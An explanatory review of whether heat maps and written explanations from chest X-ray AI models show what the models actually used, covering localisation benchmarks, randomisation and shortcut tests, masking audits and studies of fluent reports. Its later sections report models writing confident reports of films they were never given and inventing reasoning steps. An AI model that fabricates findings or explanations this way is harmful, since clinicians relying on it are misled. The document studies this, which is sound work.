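The study by Saporta and colleagues is still the main reference on this question, and later researchers have reused its outlines, which form the CheXlocalize dataset. The team compared seven ways of making heat maps. They tested Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on three network architectures (DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4), but tested Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion on DenseNet121 alone. Occlusion covers one patch of the film at a time and records how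 much the output changes.

The test used the 668 films of 500 patients in the CheXpert test set. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined ten findings: airspace opacity, atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, oedema, enlarged cardiomediastinum, lung lesion, pleural effusion, pneumothorax and support devices. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point of each. Their agreement with the first pair, rather than a perfect score, is the human benchmark for the heat maps. This is a fair standard because even on cardiomegaly, their best finding, these three reached an average IoU of only 0.72.

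Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best, but did worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24.0% lower than theirs (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%) and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (23.1% to 35.5%). These are relative differences, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.38 would count as 24%. The widest gap was on lung lesions, where IoU was 76.2% lower.

The test favoured the maps in at least two ways. The team scored the maps only on films where the classifier had also reported the finding, so missed diagnoses didn't count against them. The team also averaged the maps from many trained copies of the network. Maps from a single copy had a lower IoU on all ten findings.

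A classifier could have a high AUROC and still produce poor maps. For support devices, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.969, but the maps had an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 35.5%. Tubes and wires are long and thin, so a coarse grid captures their shape poorly. The classifier may also have detected devices partly from other signs that a patient is very ill, and the scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

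*Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) lists hit rates for individual findings alongside the rate expected from picking a cell of an 8 by 8 grid at random.

| Finding | Films | Random cell | Grad-CAM | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 175 | 16.0% | 90.3% | 97.2% |
| Oedema | 83 | 18.1% | 74.6% | about 77% |
| Consolidation | 35 | 10.4% | 73.8% | 51.0% |
| Pleural effusion | 120 | 8.6% | 50.7% | 71.8% |
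| Atelectasis | 177 | 9.5% | 50.1% | 87.0% |
| Pneumothorax | 10 | 7.5% | 39.2% | 100.0% |
| Lung lesion | 14 | 8.9% | 29.0% | 85.0% |

Grad-CAM pointed to oedema almost as reliably as the radiologists did, based on the oedema figure implied by their average of 80.1% over nine findings. Oedema is a large target, so random pointing hits it 18.1% of the time, but Grad-CAM hit it far more often than that. The results for pneumothorax and lung lesions look much worse, although they come from 10 and 14 films.

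Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings, atelectasis and consolidation, and on consolidation its IoU was 128.1% higher. This doesn't show that the maps locate these findings better than people do, because on atelectasis the maps had a hit rate of 50.1%, against the radiologists' 87.0%. The size of the outlines may explain part of the discrepancy between the two measures. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, found that the benchmark group's outlines typically covered only 68% of the area of the reference group's. A small outline inside a large one gets a low IoU even when both readers mark the same abnormality, while a large, vague heat map may cover more of the reference outline.

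### Size, shape and confidence

Saporta and colleagues also measured which features of a finding predicted a poor match. The expected IoU was 0.57 higher for the largest findings than for the smallest, 0.43 lower for the most elongated than for the most compact, and 0.26 lower for the most irregular outlines than for the least irregular. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was also wider for small, elongated or irregular findings, so the poor matches weren't only due to these findings being hard for everyone to mark.

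The number of separate areas had no clear effect on IoU. But a radiologist who inspected the maps noticed that Grad-CAM often merged several areas into one large patch. In a patient with oedema in both lungs, such a patch could extend across the heart.

The results for size and shape suggest that Grad-CAM would do badly on rib fractures, which are small and often thin. The team did not test this directly because fewer than ten films in the test set showed a fracture.

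Newer test sets do include fractures. ChestXDet10 has radiologists' boxes for ten findings, including fracture but not oedema. *SentZero* (2026) lists average hit rates of 35.1% to 48.1% on this set for three vision-language models. The rate for fractures alone could be much lower, so these averages don't show how well the maps locate them. Lung nodules are a better guide, because they are also small. *Dynamic Routing on Deep Neural Network for Thoracic Disease Classification* (2018) reports that at least a tenth of the box drawn from the Grad-CAM map overlapped the radiologist's box in 83% of cardiomegaly cases but only 12% of nodule cases. Fractures could well be harder to locate than nodules, because a non-displaced fracture is a faint line rather than a compact spot.

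Saporta and colleagues found that higher classifier probabilities went with higher IoU for all ten findings, and suggested that heat maps may be safer to use with confident positive results. The overall correlation was weak, at 0.285 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in rank. It was strongest for pneumothorax (0.734), but that figure came from only 11 positive films.

The team's scoring method may account for some of this correlation. They blanked the map whenever the probability fell below a cut-off, and a blank map over a real finding has an IoU of 0, so low probabilities were bound to go with some low scores. Hit rates don't involve blanking, and they correlated positively with confidence for only four of the ten findings.

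### Newer networks and other hospitals

Four years later, Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison with two networks trained on NIH films, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. The transformer is a newer design that cuts the image into square patches and compares every patch with every other one, instead of sliding filters across the film as a DenseNet does. On 520 findings from CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 57.5% for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

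The team also scored both networks against all the outlines and boxes available from three sources.

| Source of films | Findings | DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, United States | 191 | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| Stanford, United States | 827 | 54.1% | 36.8% |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam | 1,243 | 32.7% | 22.4% |

The type of finding again made a large difference. The DenseNet's hit rate was 96.4% for cardiomegaly on NIH films and 5.3% for pleural thickening in Hanoi. Part of the drop in Hanoi could therefore come from the mix of findings radiologists boxed there, rather than from the change of hospital.

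On Stanford films, the DenseNet's maps matched radiologists' marks better when the network had flagged the finding (68.7%), as one would expect if its correct flags are based on real signs of disease. The transformer's maps matched them less well when it had flagged the finding (15.1%, against 36.8% overall).

The DenseNet ranked Stanford films for oedema reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.83. But with the probability cut-off that the team had set on NIH films, it detected only 0.8% of the oedema cases at Stanford, down from 42.4% at the NIH. If maps were shown only for flagged findings, a doctor at Stanford would almost never have seen an oedema map, however well the maps could locate the disease.

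Vision-language models can also produce maps, often from attention weights, which record how strongly the model links each part of the image to a word or phrase. The best of these models do better than the transformer above. *HarMoE* (2026) reports hit rates of 62.0% on ChestX-ray14, up from 57.2% for the previous best method, and 84.7% on a pneumonia dataset, without using radiologists' boxes in training. Others do very badly in *XBench* (2025), where CLIP, a general-purpose model, had an average hit rate of 7.4% on ChestX-ray14. BioMedCLIP, trained on biomedical images, reached 9.1%, with 42.5% on cardiomegaly and zero on nodules.

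*XBench* also finds that models with better classification scores tend to have better maps. This is compatible with the poor maps for support devices in CheXlocalize, because a model with better maps on average may still have poor maps for a particular finding that it classifies well.

Rankings depend heavily on the test set. *SentZero* reports that a model called BioViL-T scores 35.1% on ChestXDet10 and 71.9% on MS-CXR, a dataset that pairs phrases from reports with boxes. Another model, MedKLIP, scores higher on ChestXDet10 (48.1%) but much lower on MS-CXR (40.7%). A single hit rate in a developer's announcement is therefore poor evidence of how the maps will look on another hospital's X-rays.

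General-purpose chatbots can also locate findings without a heat map. Gosai and colleagues laid a labelled grid over each CheXlocalize X-ray, told the model which finding was present, and asked for the cell where it was most prominent. GPT-5 was right 49.7% of the time, GPT-4 39.1% and MedGemma, a smaller medical model, 17.7%, compared with 59.9% for Grad-CAM. On oedema, GPT-5 scored 63.9%, at least 20 points above GPT-4. Only 6.3% of GPT-5's answers were anatomically implausible, though in one case it placed a pneumothorax in the shoulder. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, which would probably score higher.

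### How much of the match is just anatomy?

Because the heart is always near the middle of the film, a heat map that highlighted the middle of every film would score well on cardiomegaly without locating anything. Published scores rarely correct for this.

Qiu drew a box around the brightest area of each heat map, then made copies of the same size that were shifted, placed at random, or fixed at the centre of the image. If the copies match the radiologist's box as often as the original does, the heat map's score reflects the size of the box and the usual anatomy rather than the individual patient.

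The test on 984 boxes from ChestX-ray14 used a lenient threshold, counting an IoU of at least 0.1 as a match. Averaged over eight findings, Grad-CAM's boxes matched 53% of the time. The most successful copies matched 36% of the time, so about two-thirds of Grad-CAM's score could be achieved without using the location of the map's highlights. For cardiomegaly, a fixed box matched so often that Qiu dropped the finding from the count. Grad-CAM reliably beat the copies on three or four of the other seven findings, depending on how Qiu measured overlap. On the CheXlocalize films, it did so on two of eight findings or three of ten.

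These counts are probably a little low, because Qiu used whichever type of copy did best as the comparison for each finding. But the test can be passed, since the benchmark radiologists' outlines beat their own displaced copies on four to seven of the seven or eight findings Qiu could test.

Boxes can count as matches under the lenient criterion even if they fit loosely. Grad-CAM's boxes were typically 2.8 times the size of the radiologist's, and only 12% matched when Qiu required an IoU of at least 0.5. Raising the brightness threshold from 50% to 60% of the map's range made the boxes smaller and slightly increased the number of lenient matches, but it cut the strict matches to 7%. A developer can therefore change the reported accuracy considerably without changing the classifier or the map.

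Qiu also built a map without using disease labels, by comparing each part of a film with the same part of 1,000 other films and highlighting whatever looked unusual. This map matched the radiologists' boxes 50% of the time, close to Grad-CAM's 53%, although it contained no information about what the classifier had used. A heat map can evidently mark an abnormality because it looks unusual, whether or not it influenced the classifier's probability.

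### Do well-placed maps go with correct answers?

It would often help a doctor to know whether a strange-looking map is a sign that the classifier is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues ran a rough test of this by measuring how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, as opposed to the shoulders, corners and background, and checking whether the maps of correct flags were more concentrated there than those of false alarms. They had many errors to compare, since between 47% and 66% of the flags were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital.

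The concentration score separated correct flags from false alarms with an AUROC of 0.484 for the DenseNet on NIH films, no better than guessing. The network's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.646. In Hanoi, the AUROC was 0.618 for the concentration score and 0.685 for confidence. Adding the concentration score to a confidence-based error detector set up on NIH films improved the detector's AUROC by at most 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the DenseNet's detector worse.

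The likely reason is that a confident false alarm comes from something in the lungs that resembles disease, and the map highlights it just as it would highlight real disease. The comparison is limited because some of the NIH "false alarms" were probably real findings that the report-derived labels had missed. Concentration on the chest is also a much cruder measure than overlap with a particular finding, so it could only detect maps that highlighted areas outside the chest.

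### Comparing maps with gaze

Eye tracking records where radiologists look, rather than where they think the disease is, which is what outlines record. In *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), five radiologists read the same 41 films while a camera followed their eyes. They searched both lungs when assessing lung opacity, and concentrated on the top and outer edges of the lungs for pneumothorax. Their gaze paths agreed only moderately, with average correlations of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically, so a heat map can't be expected to match every radiologist's gaze closely.

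Gaze is also a less suitable standard than an outline. A radiologist checks the top of each lung to rule out a pneumothorax, and the eye tracker records that look even if nothing is there. A map of the evidence for a diagnosis should leave an area blank if the radiologist checked it and found nothing. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) reports that one model's heat maps match radiologists' gaze well, but that model was trained on gaze data, so we can't infer from this how an ordinary classifier would compare.

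### The model or the map?

When a heat map misses the radiologist's outline, the classifier, the method of drawing the map, or both could be at fault. Saporta and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical classifiers, both with a perfect AUROC. One uses the disease and the other uses a confounder, such as a chest drain. An accurate map of the second classifier would miss the outline and reveal the confounder, as heat maps are meant to do. But an inaccurate map of the first classifier would also miss the outline, and a hospital might then reject a sound classifier. IoU and hit rate are low whichever is at fault, so Saporta and colleagues conclude that nobody should use heat maps to judge whether a model is using the right part of the image.

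Chapagai and colleagues also mapped the vision transformer with LIME, which hides groups of pixels and records how the score changes, and SHAP, which divides the score among the pixels. They then compared how strongly each method's maps concentrated on the chest. LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well with each other, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.62, but Grad-CAM agreed poorly with both, at 0.08 to 0.22. This suggests that some of the transformer's low hit rate probably comes from Grad-CAM rather than from the network.

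## Do heat maps show what the model used?

Much of a heat map's overlap with a radiologist's outline can come from ordinary anatomy, as Qiu's displaced boxes showed. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) averaged all the pneumothorax outlines in their training and validation films into one map and laid it over every test film. They scored overlap with the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is a perfect match. The fixed map scored 0.142, about as good as Grad-CAM. Of the eight methods they tested, it was significantly better than four and significantly worse than only one. For pneumonia, a fixed map did better than seven of the eight.

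The fixed map contains no information about any classifier, so a good overlap score can't show that a map is faithful to the model. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, hold that a faithful map should highlight every region that substantially influences the model's output, and no others. To test this, researchers have to change the model, its training data or the X-ray, and check whether the map or the output changes.

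### Randomising the weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned. Replacing them with random numbers reduces its predictions to chance, so a map of what the trained network used should change too. For example, the two-input model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has the gradient $(w_1, w_2)$, so a map drawn from the gradient must change when the weights do.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They randomised networks one layer at a time, from the last layer back to the first, and redrew the map at each step. Grad-CAM maps changed, and so did plain gradient maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would affect the score. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random.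 Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

Integrated Gradients was harder to judge because it multiplies gradients by pixel values, which leaves the image visible in the map. After the team randomised several layers, the map still showed the shape of a bird, although the pattern of evidence for and against the label was gone. Someone checking by eye could have accepted the map as a sensible explanation of a network that could no longer recognise birds.

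Arun and colleagues repeated the test on chest films. A method passed if its maps from the original and randomised networks were no more alike than maps of two different films usually are. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed on both conditions, but XRAI, the only method that had beaten the fixed map, failed on both. A hospital that chose its heat maps by their overlap with radiologists' outlines would therefore have chosen a method that failed this test.

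A method can pass these tests in one study and fail in another. Guided Backpropagation failed in 2018 but passed on Arun and colleagues' chest X-rays. The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which covers retinal scans, a map from a randomised network was 0.963 similar to the original by one measure, where 1 is identical. But the most important tenth of its patches overlapped with the original's by only 10.9%, when chance alone would give 10%. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how researchers randomise the weights.

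Grad-CAM still passes randomisation checks in recent work. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised the final layer of their two networks, the correlation between the new maps and the originals was 0.03 for the DenseNet and −0.13 for the vision transformer. But Grad-CAM could hardly fail this check on a DenseNet, because its map is a weighted sum of feature maps and the weights come from the layer that the team randomised. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these checks necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. A method that fails isn't explaining the model, but one that passes may still highlight the wrong place. In a DenseNet, for instance, each cell in the final feature maps responds to an area of the X-ray much larger than the cell, so a bright cell over the left lung may partly reflect something outside the lung.

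Heat maps can also change when a model is retrained, which is another reason to doubt them. Arun and colleagues trained the same network twice and compared the two sets of pneumothorax maps. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 depending on the heat-map method, compared with 0.98 for two networks trained specifically to outline pneumothorax. The two classifiers may have used different evidence, in which case their maps should differ. But a doctor could still see the explanation for the same X-ray change after an update that did not change the diagnosis.

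### Planting a shortcut

To check whether a heat map highlights what a model used, researchers must already know what it used. They can arrange this by planting a shortcut in the X-rays used to train it.

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained a classifier for cardiomegaly on CheXpert films, after adding an artefact to a share of the films with cardiomegaly and to none of the others. The artefact was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, a set of bright vertical lines, or a slanting obstruction across the bottom of the film. As they raised that share from 0 to 100%, the classifier's AUROC rose to almost 1, because the test films had the same artefact.

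The team then selected test films on which adding or removing the artefact reversed the classifier's answer, so they knew the classifier relied on it. They measured how much of the artefact fell within the top 10% of the map, where a random map would score about 0.1. SHAP did extremely well on tags but much less well on the vertical lines, because it works on patches of pixels, and a patch can cover a small tag completely but not a long, thin line. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation did poorly, and Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the classifier relied on the artefact. Attri-Net gave the most consistent results. It is a classifier that first draws a map for each finding and then computes its answer from the maps.

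A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), reports that the tag, which the team had put only on films with cardiomegaly, also appeared faintly in the model's overall explanation for oedema. An enlarged heart often accompanies oedema, so the model had apparently started to treat the tag as a sign of both. Someone who tested only the cardiomegaly output would have missed this.

These tests favor the maps, because the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when nobody knows what to look for. They used hand and knee X-rays rather than chest X-rays, and added a spurious signal, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal switched its answer to the label associated with that signal in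 more than 85% of cases, and as sound if this happened in less than 10%.

When the signal was on the film, gradient-based maps could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When the signal was absent, the faulty models' maps gave no conclusive sign of a fault. The maps were also prone to false alarms, highlighting a planted signal that the model did not use. A highlighted chest drain is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relied on it, since these maps may highlight a bright, sharp-edged object whether or not the classifier uses it.

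Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped them find the planted signal without a hint about it. With a hint, only concept activation helped, and only for visible signals. This method measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user specifies in advance. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), the maps did highlight a planted background in photographs of birds and dogs, but users still didn't firmly reject the model. None of these people were judging X-rays, so the results are only weak evidence of how radiologists would do.

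*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that explanations often contain a good deal of information about an unknown shortcut, but in a form that people can't perceive. Software that compares many maps might therefore find a problem that nobody would notice on a single film. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) argues that researchers need methods that can locate shortcuts even when the signal is invisible, as it appears to be for race.

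The most favourable recent result for Grad-CAM comes from ordinary photographs. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a model trained on pictures of cars with a small white square in the top left corner. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the square 100% of the time when it was present, and in the same corner 92% of the time when it was absent. The textbook counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, because the map could reveal the shortcut even on an image without the square. That might help a developer, but a doctor would see a bright spot over an empty corner and have no way to interpret it. The result also may not carry over to chest films. Sun and colleagues found Grad-CAM poor at a similar task, and a shortcut such as the X-ray view has no single location for a map to highlight.

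### Blacking out parts of the image

Researchers plant shortcuts to test heat maps on deliberately flawed models. To test heat maps on an ordinary model, they can alter the image and see whether the model's answer changes. In a deletion test, software removes the image piece by piece, starting with the areas the heat map ranks highest. If the map shows what the model used, the model's confidence should fall faster than when the software removes pieces at random.

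Poolpol and colleagues ran this test on a breast MRI classifier. The table gives the area under the confidence curve for random removal and three of their methods. A lower area means confidence fell faster.

| Order of removal | Replaced with black | Hidden from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

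With black patches, every method in the comparison scored within 0.01 of random removal. The patches were darker than anything in the scans, and the model probably reacted to them wherever they were. When the team made the network skip the removed patches instead, Grad-CAM did much better than random removal. So black patches can make a reasonably faithful map look useless. They can also make an unimportant region look important, if the model's answer changes only because the image looks strange.

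Masking can also test a classifier without a heat map. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to detect five findings on films from PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays. They tested the classifiers on films with the lungs blacked out and on films with everything except the lungs blacked out. For all five findings, classifiers trained on full films did better on films without the lungs than on films showing only the lungs.

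This is less serious than it sounds, because a film without lungs can still contain good evidence about the heart and effusions. The heart lies mostly outside the lung outline, and so does much of the fluid in an effusion. The pneumonia results are harder to explain this way. When the team trained and tested classifiers on films with a whole rectangle around the lungs removed, the AUROC for pneumonia was still at least 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray view.

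### An audit of eight systems

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough tests of this kind on chest films, in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight systems with publicly available weights. Five were vision-language models. Two were language models that received only the question, to show how well a system could do without a film. The eighth was a vision-only classifier, made of a frozen network trained on chest films and a simple final layer for each finding.

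Of the questions, 1,852 asked whether a finding was present, and the other 696 asked whether a sentence from a report, usually one with a deliberate error, described the film accurately. For 452 of the 1,852 questions about findings, radiologists had drawn a box around the finding.

In the first test, the team kept the question the same but replaced the film with another patient's, which had either the same label for the finding (present or absent) or the opposite one. The team then counted how many of a system's originally correct answers changed. A system that uses the film properly should rarely change its answer after a same-label swap, but should usually change it after an opposite-label swap, because the old answer is now wrong.

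| System | Accuracy on all questions | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only classifier | 72.2% (1,852 questions) | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B, question only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
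| DeepSeek-R1-7B, question only | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |

The first four systems use the film, although they kept 40% to 52% of their correct answers when the new film had the opposite label. LLaVA-Med received the film but answered yes to every question. Mistral changed its answers about equally often after both swaps, so its answers depended on the film but not on whether the finding was present. The systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions about CheXpert films.

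A model can score high accuracy without using the film. On the 452 questions with boxes, the MedGemma model that never received a film scored 91.8%, higher than every multimodal model that used the film. It usually answers yes, and the finding was present in every case. On questions that require the film, Gemma outscored this model by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

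Swaps show that a system uses the film, but not which part of it. The replacement films matched the originals only on the label for one finding, so a system that detected chest drains could also do well on pneumothorax. The view may have had some influence too. For the four systems that use the film, the gap between the last two columns of the table was 23 to 42 points overall, but 16 to 34 points on questions whose three films had the same view.

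Replacing the film with random noise or a photograph of a cat was less informative. Whenever the three multimodal systems that use films answered a finding question, the answer was no. Gemma usually responded to the cat photograph with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". The test shows a system's default answer, but not what it relies on in a real film.

### Masking the radiologist's box

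To test which part of the film mattered, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the radiologist's box for each of the 452 questions that had one. They also tried blacking out a rectangle of the same size in a far corner, and another at a matching position in the chest, usually the mirror image on the other side. The table gives the share of correct answers that changed.

| System | Box | Matching position | Corner |
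|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% |

Hiding the box marked by radiologists changed more answers than hiding either of the other areas, so all four systems make some use of what radiologists mark. But the vision-only classifier kept about 94% of its correct answers with the box hidden. The team didn't draw heat maps, but a map highlighting only the box would have matched the radiologist's marking perfectly and omitted whatever else was enough to produce those answers.

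The test counts an answer as changed only if the probability crosses 50%. If hiding the box cut the probability of oedema from 95% to 55%, the answer would count as unchanged even though the box mattered. The test therefore doesn't show that 94% of the classifier's correct answers came from shortcuts.

The same problem affects the team's result on confidence. On average, all four systems were less confident in the correct answers that changed when the box was hidden than in those that didn't. The averages were 68.7% and 91.2% for the vision-only classifier, and 97.9% and 99.7% for Gemma. A doctor therefore can't take high confidence as a sign that the answer depended on the marked region. But borderline answers are the easiest to change, so the result doesn't show that confident answers are based on worse evidence.

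Black rectangles may also bias the systems toward different answers. The finding was present in all 452 cases, so a correct answer could change only from yes to no. When shown noise, the multimodal systems answered no, while the vision-only classifier answered yes to 76.6% of the images. If partly blacked-out X-rays have a similar effect, they would raise the multimodal systems' figures and lower the classifier's. Differences in the evidence the systems use may therefore explain less of the gap between 6.3% and 33.5% than they appear to.

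### Evidence outside the box

A system can also keep a correct answer after the box is hidden because the rest of the film contains evidence for it. Two radiologists in the study read 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, and were right on 86% and 82%. The eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. When the team hid the box on the films with the finding, one radiologist changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. The three multimodal systems that use the film changed 20.5% to 27.7%. The radiologist who changed 13.3% was presumably not using shortcuts, so keeping an answer after the box is hidden can be reasonable. The radiologists also knew that they should judge from the rest of the film.

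Two radiologists checked 120 of the boxes and judged that only 58 and 47, respectively, covered the finding's main location. On the films where one of the readers considered the box accurate, the two readers changed 62.2% and 24.4% of their correct answers, well above their earlier figures. The multimodal systems changed 18.9% to 35.9% of theirs, a much smaller increase. This is some evidence that the systems rely on different parts of the film than radiologists do, though each reader's figure comes from only 45 cases.

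A third radiologist joined these two for a harder set of 80 cases, all of which had the finding. The three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%. LLaVA-Med scored 100% because it always answers yes.

Some findings had several boxes, and the team hid only one at a time, which could have left a lot of marked evidence visible. On the 276 questions where the finding had only one box, Gemma's figure rose from 29.8% to 37.6%, but the vision-only classifier's rose from just 6.3% to 7.4% and Qwen's fell to 13.3%. The boxes left visible therefore explain little of the classifier's low figure.

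For two of the systems, hiding the box had the largest effect on oedema answers, changing 69.7% of MedGemma-1.5's correct answers and 50.0% of Gemma's. These figures don't clearly show that the systems use the right region, because hiding the matching position on the other side of the chest also changed 33% to 58% of the multimodal systems' correct oedema answers. Oedema is usually on both sides, so the mirrored rectangle may have covered real disease. A rectangle in the corner changed 12% to 27%, which suggests that the rectangle itself had an effect. The radiologists accepted at most one oedema box in each sample they checked, and Lotfinia and colleagues regard the masking figures for oedema as the least reliable in the study.

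A rib fracture should suit this test better, since one small rectangle could hide the whole break and leave the rest of the film intact. But fracture was not among the eight findings in the boxed films, so the audit tested fractures only with swaps. The team also left out any box smaller than 50 by 50 pixels on a 224-pixel image, or about 8 by 10 centimetres on a standard film, which would have excluded almost any fracture.

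Hiding the box changed 72.1% of Gemma's correct answers on PA films but only 21.0% on AP films, which mostly come from sicker patients. Gemma may rely more on other cues when a patient is in bed, but the two groups also had different findings, and the team didn't adjust for that.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest replacing the black rectangles with edited films in which the finding is gone and everything else still looks natural. Tools such as *RoentMod* edit films in roughly this way. For oedema, the software would have to remove the haze, the septal lines and the swollen upper-lobe vessels without changing the large heart or the view. If it left one of those signs in the film, a classifier that still reported oedema might be using real evidence.

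## Do written explanations describe the image?

A heat map only marks a location, but a written explanation contains claims that a radiologist can check. For example, "Septal lines at both lung bases, so oedema is likely" names a sign, gives its position and connects it to a diagnosis. If the film has no septal lines, the explanation is wrong, and a radiologist can see this without testing the model. It is harder to find out whether the septal lines affected the model's answer.

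### How a model writes an explanation

A vision-language model has an image encoder, which turns patches of the film into lists of numbers, and a language model, which takes those numbers together with the question. The language model then writes its response one word at a time (strictly, one word fragment at a time). The probability of a whole response is

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid x, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid x, q, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

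where *x* is the film, *q* is the question and $w_t$ is the word in position *t*. Each word depends on the film, but also on all the words before it. Training raises the probability of the words in real reports, and each word adds $-\log P$ to the loss.

Most words in a radiology report are easy to predict without the film. After "blunting of the right costophrenic", the next word is nearly always "angle", and a model that gives it a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01 to its loss. Choosing between "right" and "left" requires the film, and giving each a probability of 0.5 would add 0.69. But that is one word among many, so a model can write fluent reports long before it reliably gets the side right. When it reports oedema, it will also write "septal lines" and "perihilar haze" because radiologists do, even if it based the diagnosis on a "portable" marker in the corner of the film.

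Training a model to reason step by step doesn't necessarily fix this. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, first trained a model to imitate reasoning-style text, then rewarded it for listing the right abnormalities. Because the reward is based on the list, a model that invents its reasoning steps can earn the same reward as one that used them to find the abnormalities.

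Some developers deliberately imitate the way radiologists write. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) argues that drafts in familiar prose should make errors easier to spot. That may be right, but a style chosen for this purpose is not evidence of how the model reached its answer.

An explanation in good radiological prose can fail in three ways:

- **A false description.** In a wrist X-ray from the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, GPT-5.4 missed a fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone near the thumb, and described the bones as intact.
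- **A true description that played no part in the answer.** A model might correctly describe haze in both lungs, but would have reported oedema anyway because the film was portable.
- **An unmentioned cue.** The same explanation would also leave out the portable view, which did affect the answer.

### Descriptions of films that nobody supplied

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can write convincing descriptions of images they have not been given. The researchers asked models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed, but attached no images. They counted a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5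 wrote a structured report describing a normal heart, clear lungs and no effusion, and concluded that there was no acute abnormality.

Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence increased mirages, and most models then produced them 90–100% of the time. The models produced fewer mirages in the companies' chat interfaces than through direct software access, but most of that advantage disappeared when a line was added stating that the message had one attachment.

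Gemini 3 Pro invented diseases more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis. The team asked it to diagnose a missing chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, pathology slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes, but some of the invented diseases would call for urgent treatment. This test covered only one model, and the prompt said that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which probably encouraged the model to report an abnormality. A model can also invent a normal report, as GPT-5 did. If an upload failed for a patient with a pneumothorax, a report of clear lungs could do more harm than a false alarm.

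Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions models wrote when given an image and when given none. A detailed description is therefore very weak evidence that a model used the X-ray.

### Passing a chest X-ray test without X-rays

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. On a microscopy benchmark, for example, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of questions correctly with images and 43.8% without them, keeping 71% of its accuracy.

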